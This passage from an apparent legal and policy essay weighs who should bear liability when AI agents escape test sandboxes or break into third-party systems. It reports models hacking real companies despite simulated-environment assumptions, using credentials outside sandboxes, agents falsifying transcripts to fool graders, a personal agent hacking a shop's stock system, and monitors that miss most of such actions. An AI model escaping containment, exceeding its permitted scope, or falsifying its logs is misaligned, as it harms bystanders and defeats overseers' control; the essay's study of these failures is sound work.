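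Containment matters more because models do not reliably stop when they reach a stranger's computer. Anthropic tested this for its September assessment by recreating the conditions of its incidents. It gave models a misconfigured hacking exercise on a realistic but simulated internet, where the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious code or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, at 12%.

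These percentages don't predict how often models will misbehave in deployment, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often real work presents a model with an impossible task. The test environments were also simulated, so any model that concluded this was correct. The two newer models did serious harm only after writing that the environment was simulated, but this is not reassuring because models can't reliably tell simulated environments from real ones.

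During the real incident, Mythos 5 clearly labelled the evidence as coming from real systems in only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each output from that run by itself, they judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. The model could recognise the signs, but it seems to have interpreted them differently once it was pursuing a plan.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the real transcripts, with and without small changes. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unaltered replays. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut this to 23%, and a note from the operator forbidding it cut it to zero. The research prototype had looked the best behaved in July because it stopped when it recognised a real company. When replayed from that point, however, it stopped within ten further actions only 5.5% of the time, so its good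 conduct in the original run may have been luck.

A developer's training choices affect whether it can keep a model contained, and one of Anthropic's would interest a victim's lawyer. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle and one without them. Staff found the version without the tasks much more usable, its alignment scores were only slightly worse, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake that probably made the model worse behaved. It is harder to say whether the decision was careless, because the difference in scores was within the normal variation between training runs and Anthropic had some evidence that the tasks made models lazy.

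Newer models behave better. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, still more than 50 scenarios. Mythos 5.2 and its sister model were also more likely than other recent Claude models to suspect that they were being tested, which Anthropic concedes makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

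The test results for Mythos 5.1 show the risk of relying on any single figure. The model made no escape attempts in the simulated sandbox tests that Anthropic reported in September, but it used outside resources in 21% of the scenarios reported in November. The tests differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but a regulator who had seen only the September result would have thought the problem solved.

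### The precautions that developers now recommend

The practices Anthropic asked of its outside testers in August, its later experiments, and the other companies' disclosures give a fair idea of what reasonable care might include.

| Precaution | What it involves | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Verified isolation | No internet by default, access keys kept outside the test environment, and a check before every evaluation | Anthropic thinks isolation would have prevented its four incidents; a connection check may not reveal an unknown flaw |
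| Live monitoring | Software watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends a run that leaves its scope | Anthropic's new blocking monitors caught the recorded behaviour reliably |
| Stated limits on targets | Instructions say which systems the model may touch | A fresh reminder stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays, but one given three turns earlier stopped it in only 40% |
| A way to give up | The model can end a broken task without a penalty | The research prototype quit in every replay, within four turns of finding its target offline |
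| Vetting of partners | Outside testers commit to the same checks | No results published so far |
| Prompt notice to victims | The developer contacts the owners of affected systems | Anthropic began notifying victims three days after identifying its July cases; OpenAI took at least 29 days over the Medicare breach |

Most of these precautions cost little. A way for the model to quit a broken task is a small piece of software. In the January incident, the model tried to use one, failed because of a misconfiguration, and tried to give up seven more times. A court could easily find that a careful developer would have tested the exit.

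Monitoring is the most important precaution against unknown flaws, because it doesn't depend on predicting how a model will escape. But monitors vary a great deal. Anthropic ran an existing monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, on the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, but about 50% when staff removed the model's written reasoning and left only its actions and their results. The filters on Anthropic's released models would have stopped all three of the July cases, but an evaluator can't leave them on during a hacking exercise because they react to the instructions before the model has done anything.

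Wijk and colleagues also report that the agents at OpenAI looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, because they wrongly expected the grading software to read them, and that about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained some falsified actions. The falsification was on a small scale, but a developer would still be unwise to rely on a log that the agent can alter. A standard could require a separate record of network traffic.

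The evidence for the new monitors is also retrospective. Anthropic built them after the incidents and then tested them on those same incidents. They may work as well on the next failure, but this test can't show whether they will.

### Who could write a standard

A statute that requires reasonable care works better if engineers can look up what that means. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, was developing voluntary guidelines on agent security in March 2026, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026). The Forum, a non-profit supported by AI companies, published its own *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) in June as a preliminary overview. The brief treats agent security as a responsibility that developers, deployers and users share. Companies know the most about their own sandboxes,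 but they benefit from a standard they already meet, so a legislature would do better to let NIST set the standard and the Forum advise.

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published a toolkit for isolating agents that deals separately with the model's tools, the host computer and the network. A year later the institute's own staff gave agents an open internet connection and had nothing designed to monitor them in real time. Good guidance evidently doesn't guarantee that people will choose the right setting for a particular test.

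Biologists solved part of this problem by grading laboratories. American guidance sets four biosafety levels. At level 1, for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, staff can work at an open bench. Level 3, for microbes such as the tuberculosis bacterium, which can kill people who breathe it in, requires restricted entry and a building that draws air inwards. At level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through sealed cabinets. The guidance is advisory, but laboratories that want federal grants or permission to keep the most dangerous microbes generally have to follow it.

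A similar scale for AI could depend on how well a model hacks and whether its filters are on. A model with modest hacking skills might need only an ordinary sandbox, while one that can find unknown flaws and has its filters off might need a network with no physical connection to the internet and a person watching. This would spare small developers the cost of precautions meant for the strongest models.

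The comparison with microbiology laboratories fails in two ways. First, a laboratory usually knows which microbe it has before choosing a room, whereas a developer tests a model to find out how dangerous it is. The rule would therefore have to assume that a new model is at least as capable as the best earlier one, with some margin. Second, a model may search for a way out, which a virus doesn't do. A room that is adequate for Ebola today will therefore be adequate next year, but a sandbox that is adequate today may not be.

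Grading also doesn't prevent neglect. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from Pirbright, a high-containment site. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably leaked from old drains, whose repair had stalled partly because the organisations there disagreed about who should pay. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular was a similar problem, and a containment grade would not have resolved it.

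### Outside evaluators with employees' access

Someone also has to check that a developer follows the standard. Most outside evaluators test a model remotely and never see the developer's sandboxes or monitors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators roughly the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees have, usually at the company's offices. An evaluator could then try to escape a sandbox, or ask staff how they handled last month's alerts.

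Outside review has been tried twice. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. The result is encouraging for outside review, though Anthropic had good reason to look for these weaknesses itself. In the second trial, the METR and Redwood Research team that investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI. According to Charnock and colleagues, the team could not question the model involved or directly examine data from OpenAI's infrastructure. The team had so much material that it relied heavily on AI agents to read it. Axios reports that one of these agents had taken part in the attack.

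Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host such evaluators. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic had given METR the same access to its systems as an employee. Charnock and colleagues want the assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They also want evaluators to take unresolved concerns to the company's board and eventually, if that fails, to a government body.

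The terms on which outside reviewers get access matter as much as how much access they get. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much deeper access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Readers can see all the evidence behind the first review, but there is rather little of it, and they have to take much of the second review's better evidence on trust. Neither review would be enough for a regulator deciding whether a sandbox was adequate.

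Evaluators who depend on invitations also have reason to be tactful. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI apart from about $400,000 in computing credits, and they stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge that not wanting to deter companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting decisions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at American nuclear plants, and they don't have this worry because the plants can't refuse them entry. If legislators want embedded assessments to support a legal duty, they should probably make access compulsory and require that a regulator receive the unredacted report.

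### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful number would be how often models escape from tests that followed all the recommended precautions. It will be hard to get. If a developer runs *n* such tests without an escape, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about

3 ÷ *n*.

After 100,000 clean tests, the rate could still be as high as one in 33,000, only slightly lower than Anthropic's one in 23,501. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million clean tests, even if the tests are independent. The count would also have to start again with each more capable model.

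Deliberate escape attempts provide evidence faster. If embedded evaluators have a developer's best model try to break out of a sandbox that meets the standard, and the attempts fail month after month as models improve, a duty of reasonable containment is probably enough. If the attempts keep succeeding, a real danger remains despite reasonable care, as the American test for abnormally dangerous activities requires, and a government would have good grounds to limit which tests anyone may run.

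METR's investigation of Anthropic's four incidents may help show how much the models' behaviour contributed to them. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The first eight weeks would have ended in early November, but METR had apparently published no findings by early December. The report METR released on November 5 is a separate study of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out.

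Even a thorough report couldn't show how often a model defeats a sealed sandbox, because the connection was open in all four incidents. The Hugging Face attack could show more about that, but the investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover OpenAI's earlier escapes, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure or its planned repairs.

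## Who should owe the duty

Containment rules achieve little if each company assumes that another is following them. That is roughly what happened between Anthropic and Irregular, and there is more room for confusion after release because more companies are involved. Dickinson Wright describes a chain that runs from the developer to the vendor that packages the model, then to the business that switches the agent on and the employee who gives it a task. The owner of the system the agent breaks into may also have contributed to the breach by choosing a weak password.

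### Control, knowledge and cost

Most proposals begin by asking who had control, because it makes little sense to put a duty on someone who could not have changed what happened. According to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI*, Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, traces control through five layers of human choices: the system's objective, its training, the permissions and safeguards at deployment, the user's instructions, and monitoring afterwards. In a test, the developer chooses the objective and training, but an evaluation partner may make several of the other choices.

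What each party knows also matters. The developer usually knows most about what the model can do, while the partner knows how it wired the test network. If only actual knowledge counted, either could avoid liability by not looking for risks, so courts also ask what they should have known.

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Anthropic's research prototype scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one. If protecting each target cost its owner $500, protecting them all would cost

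9,000 × $500 = $4.5 million,

while one engineer could have tested the open connection in minutes. This comparison is a little generous to the owners, who need protection from human criminals anyway. Bloch, in *AI models broke out and attacked a third party*, warned that every organisation is at risk of attack by an AI agent, and a developer's lawyers could quote that warning against a victim that had ignored it.

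### Dividing one victim's loss

Suppose a court hearing the haulier's £30,000 claim assigns 50% of the blame to the partner that left email open, 40% to the developer and 10% to the haulier, whose clerk sent a stranger a password. Under comparative fault, the haulier loses 10% of its claim and can recover £27,000.

If liability is several, each defendant owes only its own share, so the partner owes £15,000 and the developer £12,000. If the partner is bankrupt, the haulier gets only £12,000. If liability is joint and several, the haulier can collect the full £27,000 from the developer, which must then try to recover £15,000 from the partner. The rule therefore determines whether the haulier or the developer bears the risk that a small partner can't pay.

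California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses, which would include clean-up costs, so any one of them can be made to pay the full amount. For losses such as pain and suffering, each defendant pays only its own share. Joint liability can be hard on a rich company that was 5% to blame, because it may have to pay for the others' share too, and some American states apply it only to defendants with a large share of the fault.

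### Contracts that shift the loss

Companies can also agree in advance who will bear a loss. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that contracts still govern most software risk, and that developers generally sell software "as-is" and disclaim all liability. A contract doesn't bind the haulier, which never signed it, but it can determine who ends up paying the haulier's claim.

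Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make business customers responsible for all activity under their accounts. Anthropic promises to indemnify them (cover their losses) against intellectual-property claims but not claims over a break-in. Customers must indemnify Anthropic against outsiders' claims related to their "inputs", which include instructions to the model. Apart from indemnities, each side's liability is generally capped at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months.

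Suppose a customer who has paid Anthropic $5,000 in fees gives its agent an innocent instruction, and the agent does $400,000 of damage to a stranger. Anthropic could argue that the stranger's claim relates to an input, so the customer must cover the whole judgment. The customer could reply that the claim is about the model's behaviour, and that the indemnity excludes claims arising from Anthropic's own violations of law. If the customer loses that argument, the cap would limit its recovery from Anthropic to $5,000.

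Two July 2026 model bills from the Future of Life Institute, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* and *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product*, would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to others. The institute reasons that smaller companies have little ability to test or fix the underlying model. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* also has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations".

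CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, objected to a similar restriction in New York's RAISE Act. It argued that if a mechanic modifies an engine and it explodes, the mechanic should be liable, not the engine's maker. The analogy fits a customer that removes a model's safeguards, but it is much weaker for one that uses the agent as sold. Legislators could let developers seek indemnities for customers' misuse but void any that cover the developer's own failures.

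### A test that two companies misunderstood

Irregular built the test environment and chose the fictional company's name, while Anthropic supplied the model and a prompt that set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Irregular should have known more about the network, and Anthropic should have known more about what Claude might do on it. Since either company could have tested the connection with almost no effort, a court might reasonably split most of the blame evenly.

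The victims would probably bear a small share of the responsibility. Claude got in through weak passwords and pages that required no login. The security company that ran the malicious package had a scanner that, Anthropic believes, treated packages from the public registry as safe to install. A company that routinely opens suspicious packages should perhaps keep its credentials where those packages can't reach them.

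Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is sensible, because two companies that each fix only their own half of a problem may both miss something. The statement doesn't commit Anthropic to paying all of the victims' losses.

### A public body that opens the connection

The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access, so it can't blame a misunderstanding. ETV Bharat's *UK AI Safety Body Finds OpenAI, Anthropic Agents Breached Security Rules* (2026) reports that the institute's misconfigured prompts also pushed the model towards more transgressive solutions in some runs. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute is now adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls to future evaluations. It could probably have had at least some of these safeguards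 in place in July, and most of the responsibility seems to lie with it.

The developer's share depends on how badly its model behaved compared with others. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that in an October analysis Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack on the GitHub project in 83% of replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. A developer that supplies an unusually reckless model adds to the danger. However, Anthropic says it had already described both weaknesses involved, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, in its models' published system cards, so an expert tester had some warning. A developer that tells a tester everything it knows about how a model misbehaves has a fair claim to a smaller share.

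Victims may find a government hard to sue. Since 1947, Britain has let people sue the state for its employees' carelessness. American law allows similar claims but protects officials' policy choices. In a 1972 case about sonic booms from military aircraft, the Supreme Court also refused to allow strict liability claims against the federal government. An American agency that gave a model internet access after weighing the risks might therefore owe victims nothing.

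If liability were joint and several, the developer could end up paying for a government tester's mistake. That would give it a strong reason to stop lending unreleased models to public testers, who are valuable largely because they are independent. It seems fairer to limit the developer's liability to its own share of the damages and make the government liable for its testers by statute.

### A personal agent that breaks into a shop

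Suppose a woman asks her personal agent to buy a particular pair of running shoes for up to £120. The shop's website lists them as sold out. The agent finds the shop's stock system, logs in with a default password, cancels another customer's order and buys the shoes. The shop spends £8,000 working out what happened. Axios reports a similar case from Australia, in which a man asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else from the class.

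OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users of Dots, its personal agents, responsible for what the agents do and for supervising them in a way that suits the task. The shop has not agreed to those terms, so they can't stop it from suing OpenAI. The supervision requirement is also rather unrealistic, since few people would want a shopping agent if they had to watch every click.

Dickinson Wright points out that the Restatement of Agency treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, and concludes that a company can't excuse itself by saying its agent acted on its own. This argument is more convincing for contracts than for break-ins. Someone whose agent orders shoes probably has to pay for them, but the owner of a drill that catches fire is not normally liable for the damage unless she was careless with it.

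Her position would be worse if the agent told her how it had got the shoes and she kept them. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* explains the doctrine of ratification, under which the law may treat someone who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act as having authorised it. A court would also disapprove if she had told the agent to do whatever it took.

Otherwise the developer can prevent the break-in most cheaply, because one change to the agent protects every shop its users might visit. The shop would still lose part of its claim because it left the default password in place.

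The think tank interface cites Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 as a model. Under the Act, the person in charge of a self-driving car isn't criminally liable for how the car drives itself. A separate British law makes the car's insurer compensate the victim first, then lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault. A similar scheme for personal agents would compensate the shop without it having to argue with the user, the vendor and the developer. But personal agents don't go through the regulatory approval that a self-driving car needs before it can drive itself.

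### How the proposals would assign liability

The table supposes that each proposal applied to all three cases and covered the victims' losses.

| Proposal | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI | The shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Murphy | Anthropic, if its safeguards were unreasonable | AISI, if reckless; developers, if their safeguards were unreasonable | Developer, if its safeguards were unreasonable; user, if reckless |
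| New York and Rhode Island bills | Probably no strict liability, because Anthropic was also the user and was at fault | Probably no strict liability, because AISI was at fault | Developer, unless the user was at fault |
| Porcaro | Anthropic, as user and host | AISI and the host | User and host, each for the full amount |

The Hawley-Murphy bill, as MeriTalk describes it, gives developers and operators separate duties. Separate duties suit a chain of companies because each can find out what it must do. But if the woman was not reckless and the developer's safeguards were reasonable, the shop gets no compensation.

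The state bills fill that gap by making the developer pay when nobody else is at fault. Their weakness is that even slight fault by someone else removes the developer's strict liability altogether. If the woman had carelessly clicked past one warning, the shop might have to prove that the developer was negligent or collect £8,000 from her.

Another problem with the New York State Assembly bill is that strict liability ends if the user could reasonably have anticipated the model's conduct. After a year of headlines about agents that hack, a developer could argue that anyone who reads the news could have anticipated it. The Rhode Island General Assembly bill applies a negligence test to the user instead, which is fairer, since ordering shoes through an agent isn't careless merely because agents sometimes misbehave. Both bills would work better if a user's fault reduced the developer's liability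 in proportion.

Under Porcaro's rule, the shop would normally sue the host, which has more money, but the shop could collect all its damages from the woman even if she had done nothing wrong. That is a poor result for a household product. The rule is easier to defend in a test, where the user is usually a company or public body that knows the model may attack something.

### Duties a developer can't hand to a contractor

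A company normally isn't liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, but some duties are non-delegable, which means the company is liable for how the contractor carries them out. In *Honeywill and Stein v. Larkin Brothers* (1934), a company hired photographers to take pictures inside an English cinema, and their magnesium flash set fire to a curtain. The Court of Appeal held that the company was liable to the cinema because the work was so hazardous, and that it could recover the money from the photographers.

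California's Supreme Court applied the same idea in *Maloney v. Rath* (1968). A driver's brakes failed about three months after a garage had repaired them badly. The driver had no reason to suspect a problem but was still liable for the collision. The court declined to impose strict liability, so the victim had to show that someone, though not necessarily the driver, had been careless.

A rule like this would greatly help the victims of Irregular's tests, who could sue Anthropic without finding out which company had misunderstood the other. Anthropic could then claim Irregular's share of the damages from Irregular. The rule also suits testing because the developer picks the partner, can inspect the network and can withhold the model until somebody has checked the connection. Anthropic already sets conditions for its outside testers.

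After release, a developer may have millions of customers it did not choose and whose systems it can't inspect. These customers run agents for their own purposes rather than to do the developer's work. A non-delegable duty would make the developer pay when a customer carelessly gave an agent the password to a supplier's accounts. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer should still answer for its monitoring and filters, because it controls those.

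The main objection is that a developer that must pay for its evaluators' mistakes will want to control them. It might insist on approving every test, or bring the work in-house. This is a serious worry for evaluators that choose their own tests and exist to check on the developer, but less so for a contractor hired to build an exercise. A legislature could limit the duty to hired contractors and to basic precautions such as isolation and monitoring, and leave the content of the tests alone. It would need to set out this duty in a statute, because English courts have since confined the *Honeywill* rule to exceptionally dangerous work.

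### When the weights are public

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then run the model on their own machines and undo its safety training, and the developer can no longer monitor it, correct it or switch it off. The developer controls the decision to publish, but it could not meet a duty to contain the model after that.

The online essay *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* argues that whoever runs a model should be liable for what it does. If Google ran Kimi, a Chinese model, on its own hardware, Google would be liable, and an American victim would have someone to sue in an American court. But a private individual who runs a model at home may be impossible to trace or unable to pay, and is poorly placed to discover a dangerous tendency that every copy of the model shares.

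Porcaro's rule would extend the duty to the hosting company. A host that offers a public model as a ready-made service can monitor and stop it much as a developer can with its own model, so it could reasonably owe a containment duty. A company that only rents out computers may not know which model a customer is running, so it would make more sense to require it to act once someone warns it. Anat Lior told Axios that frontier developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that hosts and deployers may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

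The Future of Life Institute's bill on catastrophic harm would make a model's original developer strictly liable for five years after publication for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe involving the model or its derivatives. A catastrophe means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in a single event or over 12 months. A shop with $50,000 in clean-up costs after a break-in would have to seek compensation some other way, because it would take 20,000 such break-ins in a year to reach $1 billion, and the developer would argue that clean-up costs aren't property damage.

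Industry groups object to strict liability for developers. Gilrein warned Rhode Island's legislators that it would discourage companies from publishing models, because a developer could have to pay for a use it wasn't involved in, didn't know about and couldn't control. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) made a similar point about AI models in general. They are right about individual uses, and publishing models has benefits. Hugging Face, for example, investigated the July attack with an openly available model after commercial ones refused to help. But a developer can find out before publishing whether its model can break into computers, and it can't take the weights back afterwards.

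When a developer publishes a model's weights, the containment duty should arguably fall on whoever runs the model, and the developer should have a separate duty to test the model before publication. The tests should include a version without the safety training, because other people will be able to remove it. The developer could also remain liable for catastrophes too large for the person running the model to pay for, if they were foreseeable when it published the weights.
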